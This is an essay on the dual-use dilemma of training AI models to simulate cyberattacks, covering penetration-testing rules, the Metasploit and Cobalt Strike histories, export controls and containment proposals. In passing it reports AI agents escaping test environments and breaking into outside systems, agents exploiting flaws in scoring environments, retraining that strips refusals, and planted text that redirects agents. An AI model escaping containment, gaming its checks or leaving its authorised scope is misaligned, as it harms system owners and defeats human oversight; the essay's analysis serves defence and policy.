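# Training AI models to simulate cyberattacks: the dual-use dilemma

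## What an AI attack simulator is and why it poses a dilemma

An AI attack simulator is an AI model, or a program built around one, that attacks a computer system with the owner's permission so that the owner can find and fix weaknesses. People have done this work for decades, usually calling it penetration testing, and AI developers now train models for it. OpenAI announced in *GPT‑6 Cyber* (November 2026) that it had trained its newest model of this kind to find flaws an intruder could use while staying within limits that researchers set. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, counted it as OpenAI's fourth cyber-specific model of the year. Such a model is a general model that the developer has trained further on security work and trained to refuse less of it.

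Only a small number of approved customers could use GPT-6 Cyber at first. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) attributes this limit to concern that the model could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands. Security researchers and AI developers disagree about whether anyone should build such models and, if so, who should have them.

### One company's test

Suppose a company of forty people runs an online booking service for dental clinics. Its servers hold patients' names, phone numbers and appointment histories. The owner wants to know whether a stranger could get at this data, so she hires two testers for a week.

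She has bought a penetration test, which is an authorised, time-limited attempt to break into a system, followed by a report to its owner. *CHECK penetration testing*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says that testers use "the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". The agency compares the test to a health check, which finds high blood pressure while there is still time to treat it.

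Before the test, the testers and the owner agree on the dates and the scope, meaning the systems and actions she has authorised. The scope includes the booking website but not the card processor, which belongs to another firm that hasn't agreed to the test. MHCLG's *How to arrange and manage penetration tests*, a British ministry's guide for its own staff, requires agreement on both the dates and the scope, and recommends a test at least every twelve months.

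The testers start with a scan, an automated search for known weaknesses that only lists them. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) distinguishes this kind of vulnerability assessment, which is usually automated and doesn't make use of the weaknesses, from a penetration test, in which a tester explores the system, mostly by hand, to find a real flaw and use it. On the third day, one of the testers notices that the website accepts a request it should reject. He writes an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses a software flaw to gain unauthorised access or control. With it he opens one clinic's appointment list, and the testers include this finding in their report.

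If the testers find a flaw because the company neglected last year's update, the software's maker already knows about it and has a fix. A zero-day is a flaw that the maker doesn't know about and that has no fix. If the testers find one, every other customer of the software is exposed to it too, and the testers know a secret that a criminal would pay for.

For a more demanding test, the owner could have used a red team, a group of testers who act as an adversary pursuing a goal, such as obtaining one clinic's full patient list, often without warning the staff who watch the systems. (Many writers use "red teaming" more loosely, for any probing of a system's weaknesses.) In adversary emulation, the testers copy the known behaviour of a particular real attacker, such as a criminal group that targets health companies. In *Adversary Emulation Plans*, MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues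 attackers' behaviour, asks testers to behave generally like the chosen group but leaves them some latitude in the details. MITRE built the plans from public reports and concedes that they have the same gaps as those reports. Few of the reports describe how attackers chain their techniques together.

All of this could also happen away from the live service, in a cyber range, which is a closed, simulated network for practising or measuring attack and defence. A range that copied the booking company's servers would let testers try things that would be too risky on a system holding patients' data.

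An attack simulator takes over some or all of the testers' work, and whoever sets it up decides how much. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) sorts security systems into four levels of autonomy, from those that only make recommendations to those that plan and carry out a whole operation with little or no human involvement. The levels describe the authority that designers gave the system, not its skill. The same model can be used in an assistant that waits for a tester's approval or in one that acts without it.

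### How a model becomes a capable attacker

A language model on its own answers a question in one pass, whereas an agent, as Shahriar and colleagues describe it, works in a loop. It gathers what it needs, chooses an action, carries it out with a tool, reads the result and adjusts. The program around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the tools, the memory and the rules for when to stop.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of AI attackers into three stages. The first is knowledge models, which developers make by training a language model on a large body of security text. Such a model can analyse a security problem and explain it to the booking company's programmers, but it does not act. These models were mature and widely available by February 2026, when the paper appeared.

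In a workflow agent, human experts write down the steps a practitioner would follow, and a program leads the model through them, passing the model's choices to ordinary security tools and the results back to the model. Much of the expertise is therefore in the procedure. Zhuo and colleagues write that these agents are limited by their fixed sequences and brittle reasoning, and that they do not learn from one test to the next. How much of the agents' skill comes from the scaffold, meaning the procedure and program around the model, is open to dispute. Shahriar and colleagues conclude from the literature that the offensive power of such agents comes from the scaffold rather than from the base model. But Happe and colleagues report that existing agents improved substantially once they ran on the models of late 2025, which suggests that the model plays a larger role.

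The last stage is trained agents, which developers create by putting a model in environments where it can attempt attacks and adjusting the model itself according to what works. Zhuo and colleagues take software engineering as the precedent. Early systems for repairing code followed procedures designed by experts. Once researchers had environments where they could run the code and check the repair, they began to train models on the task directly. In February 2026 the paper called this stage "underexplored" for security, but that is out of date. By August, OpenAI had trained a model called GPT-5.6-Cyber specifically to get better at finding zero-days and combining exploits (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026).

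Security suits reinforcement learning because success is easy to check. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, each attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Scoring is usually the bottleneck. If the task is to write a legal brief, a person has to read every attempt, or a second model has to guess what a person would think. Zhuo and colleagues point out that an exploit either triggers the flaw or fails to. The builders of a cyber range know which weaknesses they put in it, so a short program can record whether the agent got through, thousands of times a day and without an expert present. Because the score depends only on the outcome, the agent can earn it with a strategy that no human has written down. Ranges also ease a shortage of data, since records of complex real attacks are hard to get and publishing them raises ethical problems.

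However, the check has to be sound. Zhuo and colleagues cite work on hacking competitions in which agents exploited mistakes in the test environment instead of solving the task. A simple check like this also leaves out most of what the booking company cares about. Unless the developers add further checks, it shows only that the agent got in, not whether the agent went out of scope or broke something on the way.

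A model can also become a capable attacker without going through the three stages. Finding flaws in software has much in common with writing it, so a model that becomes very good at coding may also become good at finding flaws, without anyone intending it. Happe and colleagues give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic built it for long-running coding work and did not specifically train it for cybersecurity, but it showed advanced offensive ability, and Anthropic limited public access to it.

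### The dilemma

A penetration test is a way of gaining assurance. Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)*, which passes on the British agency's guidance, likens it to a financial audit: the finance team tracks the money day to day, and the auditors check that the team's processes are sufficient. So a company may change its behaviour because of a report that found nothing, for instance by cancelling a security project planned for the autumn.

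How much a clean report should reassure a system's owner depends on the skill of whoever produced it. *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, reproduces an American federal standard that describes a penetration test as an attempt to duplicate the actions of adversaries under constraints of time, resources and skills. As a hypothetical example, suppose the owner of the booking company thinks there is a 50% chance that her system has a serious hole. If the simulator would find such a hole 90% of the time and it finds nothing, she should lower her estimate to about 9%. If it would find the hole only 20% of the time, a clean report should lower her estimate only to about 44%. A weak simulator does harm when she trusts its clean report as much as she would trust one from a strong simulator.

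The dilemma is that a weak simulator gives false reassurance, while a strong one gives its skills to anyone who steals it or lies on the application form to get it. A clean report is worth having if the simulator had a nine-in-ten chance of getting into a vulnerable system, but anyone else running the same model would have roughly the same chance.

A thief's chance of success is only roughly the same as a tester's, because testers may have accounts, documents and the owner's cooperation, and they need not hide. In any case, policy depends on uplift, the extra harm a person can do by using a model. A skilled intruder who could have broken into the booking company anyway saves some time, while a person with a grudge and no training may gain the whole ability to break in. Happe and colleagues count the sharp drop in the skill a user needs among the main differences between AI agents and older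 attack tools.

Zhuo and colleagues give reason to doubt that a simulator can be strong enough to be useful yet too weak to be dangerous. The attacker they consider wants money and does not much mind whose, so failed attempts matter little and a low success rate is enough. A model that gets into one system in a hundred is close to worthless for testing the booking company, but an attacker who used it on ten thousand small companies would get into about a hundred of them. On this reasoning, a simulator becomes profitable to criminals well before it can reassure owners that their systems are secure, and weakening it can remove the benefit while leaving much of the harm. The argument holds only if attempts take little money or effort and one victim is as good as another, so it does not apply to a spy who wants one particular ministry's files. Zhuo and colleagues also consider the objection that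 real attackers need stealth and reliability, which models may lack. They reply that phishing kits and earlier exploit tools were also unreliable at first but still made money.

### Three decisions

Disputes about attack simulators tend to run together three decisions that a developer can take separately:

1. Whether to train the capability, that is, to put effort into making a model better at attacking.
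2. Whether to remove refusals, so that a model which is able to help with an attack will actually do so when asked.
3. Whom to admit to the resulting model.

Refusals come from two places. The model itself may decline because its developer trained it to, or a system-level safeguard, a filter outside the model that screens requests and answers, may block the exchange. Both can block legitimate work, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes defenders who met high refusal rates across the leading models. In Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for defenders, one access tier (a level of permission that sets which model a verified user gets and which safeguards stay on) removes the filters but leaves the general model unchanged. That model still refused some requests, such as testing systems in live use, so OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber both to refuse less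 and to attack better. A critic of GPT-5.6-Cyber could reasonably object to any of three separate things: the extra skill, the reduced refusals or the list of customers.

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical work can apply for Mythos. The two have identical capabilities and differ only in which requests they refuse and who can use them. A developer can also withhold a model from everyone for a time. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was delaying Astra, a forthcoming model, because it had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

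With an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain, the developer controls only one of the three decisions: whether to train the capability and publish it. Zhuo and colleagues note that a little further training can undo a model's refusals, and once the parameters are public, the developer can't control who uses the model.

### Four views and where they part

The first view is that attack simulators should be contained. Zhuo and colleagues argue that AI-driven attacks are inevitable, so defenders must build strong attack agents before their adversaries do and run them only in audited cyber ranges. They would let only the products of the attacks leave the range, such as patches, tests and agents that can only defend.

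Others would give it to vetted defenders first. This is a form of differential access, which means deciding who can use a capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. OpenAI argues for giving trusted users its best models before attackers use AI at scale, and Riley notes that Google and Anthropic also favour vetted users in some form.

People who favor open access to such a simulator believe that restrictions mostly take tools away from law-abiding users. When the United States restricted Anthropic's Fable 5, about 100 security researchers signed a letter arguing that the ban took the best models from defenders without removing any real risk, The Next Web reported.

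The remaining view is that developers should not deliberately add attack skills to a model, because a capability that nobody built cannot leak. This view draws on an old principle of security engineering, which Happe and colleagues state as a duty to withhold any tool that lowers the barrier to malicious use significantly more than it aids defence.

These views rest on different answers to a handful of factual questions:

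- How well do the models attack systems that resemble real ones, with protections switched on and staff watching? If they do it badly, there is little to contain and little worth sharing.
- Would attackers reach the same ability without the developers' help, and how soon? Containment and openness both assume that they would. Restraint buys little unless the answer is no, or at least "not for some time".
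- Does an attack agent stay within its scope? A sealed range makes mistakes cheaper, while an agent on a customer's live network has only its training and its permissions to hold it.
- Can a developer keep access to defenders, given stolen accounts, dishonest applicants and rival models that anyone can download? The case for vetted access depends on this more than any other.
- Do defenders turn a head start into repairs? Somebody at the booking company still has to install the fix.

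## The rules of penetration testing and the history of its tools

Long before AI models could carry out cyberattacks, penetration testers worked out rules that separate their work from crime. They also built attack tools, which criminals then started using. Professional bodies now take most of their rules for attack simulators from penetration testing. The tools are useful as evidence because some makers gave theirs to everyone, while others sold only to customers they had checked.

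### What makes an attack acceptable

The testers at the booking company may send the website exactly the same requests as an intruder would, but they have written permission, signed before the test by somebody entitled to give it. It isn't always clear who that is. The owner can authorise an attack on her own software, but the software probably runs on rented servers, and the hosting company has its own conditions. PTP (2024), a testing firm that sells to the British public sector, includes among its planning questions whether all parties have authorised the test. In 2019 a sheriff in Iowa jailed two testers whom the state's court administration had hired to break into a county courthouse. They carried a signed letter, but the sheriff held that the state had no right to permit a break-in at a county building. Prosecutors dropped the charges months later.

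The scope and rules of engagement set out which systems the testers may attack and how. The *Autonomous Pentest Assurance Standard (APAS)* (2026), from the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, contains an unusually full list of such rules for AI-run tests. The parties write down the hours when testing is forbidden, the addresses the attack will come from, and the people to call in an emergency. They also declare whether the security staff know about the test. If the staff don't know, someone has to be available who can tell them whether an alarm comes from the test or a real intruder.

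That person, or the owner, must also be able to stop the test, because tests sometimes crash the systems they probe. Even an authorized test can leave a clinic unable to see its appointments. Stopping a test usually just takes a phone call to the tester, who then stops work.

A successful test usually exposes something private. A tester who opens a clinic's appointment list, for example, sees patients' names. Careful testers therefore take only the data they need to prove the flaw, store it securely and delete it after an agreed period. They then report each flaw in enough detail for the owner to reproduce and fix it, and list what they did not test.

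Some findings concern people outside the contract. If the flaw is in software that the booking company bought, the testers normally follow coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker privately, allowing time for a fix and publishing afterwards. Happe and colleagues trace a long dispute over this practice. Many practitioners wanted immediate, full disclosure because it warned defenders and forced makers to act, while makers and national response teams preferred coordination.

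### What the law adds

In the United States, the main statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the authorisation one has. It also lets victims sue over some losses. Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 makes it a crime to use a computer with intent to gain access that one knows is unauthorised. Because both statutes depend on authorisation, the owner's letter makes the test lawful, but only within the limits it sets. A tester who follows a connection from the booking website into the card processor's systems is no longer protected by the letter, even if he meant well and found something the processor would want to know.

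The United States and Britain have differed in how they treat researchers who act in good faith but without written authorization. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, though the policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing. Britain's Computer Misuse Act, as originally passed, contained no defence for such research.

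Parliament later added an offence to the Computer Misuse Act that covers tools. Since 2008, it has been a crime in England to supply a program while believing that someone is likely to use it to break the Act. Read strictly, this could cover the maker of almost any good testing tool, so prosecutors are told to consider whether the tool has wide legitimate use and is sold through ordinary channels. An AI developer who sells an attack simulator in Britain would presumably want to meet both criteria.

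### Accreditation and threat-led tests

Permission makes a penetration test lawful but doesn't ensure its quality, which customers without hacking skills are badly placed to judge. Accreditation is meant to help by showing that testers are competent. The *Defensible Penetration Test* guidance from CREST (2023), an industry body that accredits testing companies and certifies individual testers, has an appendix on who is suitably qualified. For work on British government systems, the NCSC's *CHECK Scheme Standard* sets requirements for the company, its testing method and its reports, and member companies must perform CHECK tests regularly to remain members. Individuals hold the senior qualifications. UK Government Security lists chartered status for its most senior testing role, whose holder is the key decision maker on reports.

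Banks face a more demanding kind of penetration test. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* describes a scheme in which one team of specialists studies who would want to attack a particular bank and how those attackers work, and testers then imitate them. This is close to the adversary emulation that MITRE's plans support. The process has four phases: planning, intelligence, attack and a closing review. CREST accredits the firms that carry it out. The targets are what the Bank of England calls important business services, such as payments, and British financial regulators have made the tests part of their supervision.

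The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. At first, participation was largely up to national authorities. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) made threat-led testing a legal duty. Since January 2025, larger financial firms selected by their authorities have had to undergo such a test on live systems at least every three years. DORA also requires testers to be reputable, to hold a certification or follow a formal code of conduct, and to carry insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. The detailed rules require a team manager with at least five years' experience, which is hard to apply to software.

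Expectations are less strict elsewhere. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Penetration Testing Guidelines* (2024) gives banks, and the vendors and contractors who test for them, a baseline framework that draws on industry practice.

### Metasploit, which anyone could download

In 2003 the programmer H. D. Moore released Metasploit, a free collection of exploits in a common format, with the software to run them. Exploits had circulated before, but often as code fragments that only an expert could get working. Metasploit made them reliable and easy to use. Critics objected because people who could never have written an exploit could now run one before many organisations had installed the fix.

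Defenders of the release answered with the argument for full disclosure, now applied to a whole set of tools. Serious criminals already had such code, they said, but the people running ordinary networks did not. With Metasploit, an administrator could check that a fix had worked or show a sceptical manager that a flaw was real. Software makers would also find it harder to dismiss a flaw as theoretical.

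Metasploit became a standard tool for penetration testers. The security company Rapid7 bought it in 2009 and kept the core free, and courses for new testers still teach it. Criminals still use it too. In Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review*, which tracks servers used for attacks, Metasploit held its position among offensive tools more than twenty years after its release. There is no comparable count of the flaws that administrators fixed because they could demonstrate them, so the history can't show that the release did more good than harm. It does suggest that penetration testing can function as a profession when its tools are openly available, and that a popular attack tool stays in use.

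It is doubtful how far this supports the open release of an AI agent. Happe and colleagues point out that Metasploit let more people use exploits, but it contained a curated set of them and its operator chose the target. An agent improvises, which also disrupts the usual practice of disclosing a flaw before releasing a tool that exploits it. The developer of a tool that exploits one flaw can warn the software's maker and withhold the tool until a fix is out, but an agent can find flaws in thousands of products, so its developer has no particular maker to warn and no single fix to wait for.

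### Cobalt Strike, which was supposed to reach only vetted buyers

Cobalt Strike is a commercial product whose seller vetted buyers. Red teams use it mainly after they have got into a network, to control the machines they have reached and imitate a patient intruder. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* dates its development to 2012 and its purchase by the security firm Fortra to 2020.

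According to Britain's National Crime Agency, criminals had been downloading pirated and unlicensed versions of Cobalt Strike from illegal marketplaces since the mid-2010s, and investigators found the software in cases involving the Ryuk, Trickbot and Conti malware. The agency adds that legal versions came with a range of tools, free training guides and videos, so criminals who adopted the software needed little money or sophistication. This bears directly on the dilemma of attack simulators, because the features that made the product useful to red teams also made it attractive to criminals.

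Cobalt Strike's vetting may have worked at the point of sale, but buyers received the program itself, and one leaked copy could supply any number of people who had never been vetted. An AI model that customers use over a network avoids this problem as long as nobody steals the model, because customers never hold a copy. Open-weight models are much closer to Cobalt Strike, since their users do hold a copy.

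In 2023, Fortra, Microsoft and a group that shares threat information among health organisations began legal and technical action against cracked older copies of the software. Microsoft described the campaign as broader and more complex than its previous work. A police operation called Morpheus followed in the last week of June 2024, after more than two and a half years of preparation. It targeted 690 instances of the software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries, and 593 of those instances (86%) were offline by the end of the week. The operation targeted servers that criminals were already running, so the pirated program could still be installed on new ones.

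In March 2025 Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had dropped by 80% in two years. Fortra and its partners had seized more than 200 domains and cut the average time between detection and takedown to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

Counts by other organisations make that success look less clear. Cobalt Strike still made up about half of Recorded Future's detections of offensive tools in 2025, although its share was falling, partly because the company had begun to look for more kinds of tool. Spamhaus tracks the servers that criminals use to control infected machines. Its *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) counted 3,451 running Cobalt Strike in the second half of 2025, more than for any other malware. Fortra's and Spamhaus' figures can differ because Fortra counts unauthorised copies and Spamhaus counts servers, but there is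 still some tension between an 80% fall by March and Cobalt Strike ranking first at the end of the same year.

The big fall in the Spamhaus figures came afterwards, in the first half of 2026, when the count for Cobalt Strike dropped by 68%, to 1,110. Over the same months Sliver, a free, open-source tool for the same kind of work, rose from 1,904 to 3,008 and took first place. Fortra had told ITPro that it expected attackers to change their methods, for instance by using less popular tools. Spamhaus leaves open whether police action, the criminals' own preferences or both explain the change.

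Some of the criminals probably just switched tools. But Sliver gained only about 1,100 servers while Cobalt Strike lost about 2,300. The combined total for these two and Havoc, another testing framework that Spamhaus ranked in both periods, fell by about 24%. The number of criminal control servers of all kinds fell by 30%, so even this drop may have little to do with the crackdown. I would credit the police with, at most, making one favourite tool scarcer about a decade after the piracy began.

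### The export controls of 2013

Governments have also tried to control attack tools by restricting their export. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among some forty states to restrict exports of weapons and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In 2013 its members added "intrusion software" to the control list, largely because companies were selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents and journalists.

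The drafters tried to spare defenders by leaving intrusion software itself uncontrolled. They instead controlled the systems that create, deliver or command it, and the technology for developing it. But that description fits a commercial penetration testing product fairly well, and it could also cover an email in which a researcher explains to a foreign software maker how an attacker might use a flaw. When the US government proposed its own version in 2015, researchers, major software makers and the companies that run bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) objected. Happe and colleagues record their complaint that the controls hindered routine work such as sharing details of flaws across borders. The United States declined to implement the text as written, and in 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response.

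It took four years to exclude activities that nobody had meant to restrict. Happe and colleagues conclude that any future regime should define the controlled items narrowly, exempt research explicitly and involve security researchers in the drafting. The arrangement's general exemption for software in the public domain also limited the controls, which could bind a company that sold an attack tool to vetted customers but not a programmer who released a similar tool to everyone.

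### What carries over to an AI agent

In 2026 professional bodies began to rewrite the rules for tests that AI runs. OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation for software security, published a draft standard in April with 173 requirements in three cumulative tiers, the lowest of which has 72. The Cloud Security Alliance's standard deals mainly with whether a customer can rely on the results. Companies that sell such tests were involved in both standards. The Alliance's lead authors work for Terra Security, and Astra Security supported OWASP's draft.

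Most rules about the engagement carry over to AI agents, but they need a different form. A human tester understands the scope and has reasons to respect it, whereas an agent receives the scope as text and may encounter other text that an opponent planted in the target system to redirect it. OWASP's lowest tier therefore requires a list of permitted actions, enforced outside the model, and a human decision before any irreversible step.

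The practice of phoning the operator to stop a test also has to change when an AI agent runs it. An agent can finish in hours a test that used to take days, according to a Cloud Security Alliance guide to such agents. Much can go wrong while someone tries to reach the operator. Under the Alliance's standard, the stop mechanism must work independently of the agent's decisions and within a declared time. If the people overseeing the agent lose their connection to it, the agent must suspend the attack. Afterwards, the operator accounts for every login and connection that the test created.

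Unless the model runs on the tester's own machines, any data the agent accesses goes to the model's provider, so the patients' names in the booking company's test could end up with an AI company that the owner never hired. Under the Alliance's standard, the operator must declare where the data goes, how long it stays there and whether anyone will train a model on it.

Accreditation is harder to transfer to AI agents, because it assumes that the tester who passed the exam is the one who does the test. A provider can replace the model behind an agent overnight. The Alliance's rules therefore tie each claim about an agent to a particular configuration and void it after any material change to the model, its instructions or its tools. Evaluators must also compare runs in which the agent can detect that it is being evaluated with runs in which it can't. None of this is in operation yet, because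 the Alliance can't certify anyone until it publishes companion documents. OWASP has no certification body and accepts self-assessment, and it doesn't require a platform to have qualified operators until the second tier.

In July 2026, CREST opened an accreditation for companies that use AI in penetration tests, which it says should happen in a "controlled, authorised and professionally supervised way". Simpson (2026), announcing it for CREST, reported that 69% of testing providers already used AI, so most had adopted it before the accreditation existed. The scheme is optional, but Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* notes that CREST can enforce it through its existing complaints and discipline process. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (2026) reported that the first group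 had ten companies. CREST's *Helping shape the future of AI in cybersecurity* still listed rules for AI in threat-led tests, the kind that DORA requires, as coming soon.

Criminal law is harder to apply to AI agents than the other rules are. Nobody can jail an agent, and the American and British offences depend on what a person intended or knew. Suppose the booking company's agent enters the card processor's systems, although its operator honestly believed it would stay in scope. The processor has suffered an intrusion, but it may be hard to find anyone who had the state of mind the offence requires. The processor might still sue for negligence.

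Happe and colleagues would start from the ordinary rule that a person who delegates a task stays responsible for its foreseeable consequences. They are less sure about the toolmaker. Suppose a maker builds good safeguards into an agent, and a user later swaps in a stronger model that gets around them in a way nobody could have anticipated. They think the maker is then less to blame, even though the tool contributed to the harm. What counts as foreseeable changes with experience. After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during tests in 2026, an operator can hardly claim that such a break-in was unforeseeable.

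Happe and colleagues suggest using existing laws such as DORA to require human oversight at regulated companies. They say this guards against accidents but not malicious use, since criminals would approve each step of their own attacks.

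## The case for training strong attackers and keeping them contained

The rules of penetration testing constrain only people who intend to follow them. Zhuo and colleagues argue for building a strong attacker and containing it on the grounds that criminals will use AI whatever the professional bodies decide.

### Skilled labour used to limit attackers

An expert can take months to develop a serious exploit, and most of that work is the same whether the exploit works on one victim or a million. Skilled attackers therefore went after widely used software or rich targets. Zhuo and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the American credit bureau, where attackers needed months to get the data out. Smaller organisations mostly faced automated tools that try the same known flaws on everyone. The dental booking company's website runs on code that nobody else uses, and it was safe from more skilled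 attacks mainly because it wasn't worth an expert's time.

AI agents could end that protection. An attack pays when the chance of success multiplied by the takings exceeds the cost. Suppose a break-in at the booking company would earn a criminal £20,000. A tailored attempt that takes £10,000 of expert labour has to work half the time to break even, but an agent's £50 attempt has to work only once in 400 tries. Zhuo and colleagues expect agents to raise the takings as well. Ransomware gangs have tended to treat their victims alike because studying each one cost too much, whereas an agent could read a victim's files and tailor the demand. Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, similarly feared that agents would give attackers the advantage unless new kinds of AI-assisted defence appeared.

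Zhuo and colleagues argue that defenders need an attacker of their own because ordinary defensive tools find flaws but are poor at predicting how someone would exploit those flaws. A scanner might give the booking company's two programmers 300 warnings, while an attacker that gets in shows them which three to fix this week.

A trained attacker can also expose defences that only look strong. *Trident* (2026) pitted a small language model, trained to plan attacks, against automated defenders in simulated networks. In one simulator, the model cut the defenders' score by more than 99%, and it learned by itself to avoid decoys. The model had only 7 billion parameters, so people with modest equipment could also use this kind of attacker.

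### Safeguards bind customers

Developers currently rely on preventing misuse, but Zhuo and colleagues argue that each method falls short. Removing exploits from the training data leaves the model's general ability to reason about code, which is enough to find new flaws. A little retraining removes a model's refusals. Editing a model's internal workings to suppress dangerous behaviour often fails in unfamiliar situations. A filter that judges single requests can miss an attack made up of harmless-looking steps, and people who run their own copy of a model can leave the filter out. Access controls stop helping once somebody leaks or publishes a comparable model.

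Tests in 2026 support much of this. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely hindered the testers. A long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Anthropic's older Opus 4.5, and the two models got about equally far. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, helped with exploits and attack operations without objection.

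But the same tests show that withholding a model still delays criminals' access to comparable capabilities. AISI put the open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, placed Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models. So a criminal can run a capable model with no working safeguards, but it will probably be several months behind the best closed models.

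### Three protections

Zhuo and colleagues accept that teaching agents to hack is defensible only if the skill serves defence. They would begin with release tiers, in which developers test every version of an attack agent on standard tasks and use the results to decide where it may run and who may use it. The tiers depend heavily on these tests, and Zhuo and colleagues found that the benchmarks of early 2026 left out critical steps, such as chaining several exploits together. A developer who set tiers by those benchmarks could release an agent without knowing that it could carry out those steps.

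The main barrier is confinement. The agent would run only in audited cyber ranges that closely copy real systems, have no internet access and give the agent only the tools it needs. Tamper-evident logs, which reveal any later alteration, would record every tool call and failure. Auditors could use the logs to check what the agent did, and defenders could study them to see how an attack unfolds.

*Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (Malikussaid and Sutiyo, 2025) calls for stricter rules for an agent that attacks simulated industrial plants. It proposes adding a review board that can halt the research and fixed limits that keep the agent away from safety equipment.

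Confinement has proved difficult: agents from several developers got out of their test environments in 2026. That October, American security agencies issued voluntary guidance on securing such environments. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes the guidance as the federal government's most detailed on the subject. Isolation also makes tests somewhat less realistic. The booking company's website connects to a card processor and a hosting company, so a sealed range has to imitate both, and any flaw in the real connections would be missing from the imitation.

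Finally, developers have to convert the attacker's discoveries into a safer form before those discoveries leave the range. They would use the agent's record of each confirmed flaw to produce a suggested patch and a test that catches the flaw if it returns. They would also use these records to train separate agents that only detect, explain and repair flaws, which they could release widely. *RvB* (2026) describes a working version of the repair step. An attack agent writes up each successful attack, and a second agent finds the fault, writes a patch and checks that the software still works. If the first patch fails, the second agent gets up to three more tries.

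Malikussaid and Sutiyo went further and trained an attacker and a detector against each other in a simulated chemical plant. They scored the detector on a measure that combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are real, where 1 is perfect. On an attack devised by the trained attacker, the detector scored 0.89 with joint training and 0.65 without it. Some of that gain was inevitable because the detector had practised against the same attacker. They concede this but reply that they were testing a process for continual adaptation rather than defence against a fixed set of attacks. The test would have been more convincing with an attacker that the detector had not trained against.

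It is doubtful that a defensive agent can be as harmless as the plan requires. An agent that can explain exactly why a flaw is dangerous already has much of what it would need to exploit it. If the released agent could attack but has learned to decline, a little retraining would undo the refusals, by Zhuo and colleagues' own argument. They would have to show that the agent lacks the skill to attack, and they report no test of that.

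### Testing for others without handing over the model

The owner of a strong attacker can also run it for others. A 2025 proposal for adversarial testing as a service reserves this arrangement for models too dangerous to share with more than a few cleared individuals. A government or developer would keep the model, use it to attack consenting customers as a hostile state would, and give them the findings. The operator could also privately warn software makers about flaws the model found.

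Customers have no direct access to the attacker, so they have no copy to leak, which was Cobalt Strike's weakness, and no login to the model for thieves to steal. The service also lets defenders practise against a strong attacker. If the model were locked away completely, a hostile state might still build or steal an equivalent, and defenders would then face it without having practised against anything as good.

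The US National Security Agency (NSA) already runs a similar programme, using a commercial testing product rather than a secret model. It offers free automated penetration tests to small defence contractors, many of which are "under-resourced", according to an NSA official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *1000 DoD Contractors Now Covered by NSA’s Free Cyber Services Program*. In 2024 the programme covered 200 organisations and found 50,000 flaws in 20,000 hours of testing, according to SC Media's *Free NSA cyber services program expands*. The contractors had dealt with 70% of the flaws, which suggests that customers will act on findings without seeing much of the attacker.

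Capacity is a problem, however. The programme was to grow to 1,000 organisations in 2025, about 1% of the more than 100,000 companies that NSA counts in the American defence industry. A stronger model could do more of the attacking, but people would still have to agree the scope with each customer, arrange access and explain the results. A private developer would also have to recover the cost of setting up the service, and might charge more than a water utility or a forty-person booking company can pay. Developers can serve more customers by working through existing security firms, as Anthropic did in October 2026 with a programme to protect critical infrastructure (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*).

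Customers also have to trust the operator a great deal. They give it access to sensitive systems but may get only redacted lessons, because the operator wants to protect its techniques. A customer who can't see what the attacker tried has little basis for judging a clean report. If an intelligence agency runs the service, the customer may wonder whether the agency will report a valuable flaw or save it for its own operations. The NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for about five years before Microsoft learned of it in 2017. By then the agency had lost control of its exploit, and criminals and hostile states could use it. The WannaCry attack, which used the exploit, disrupted hospitals across England that spring. Malikussaid and Sutiyo, who consider selling their own attack agent as a service, think this would require institutional trust that is "currently unprecedented".

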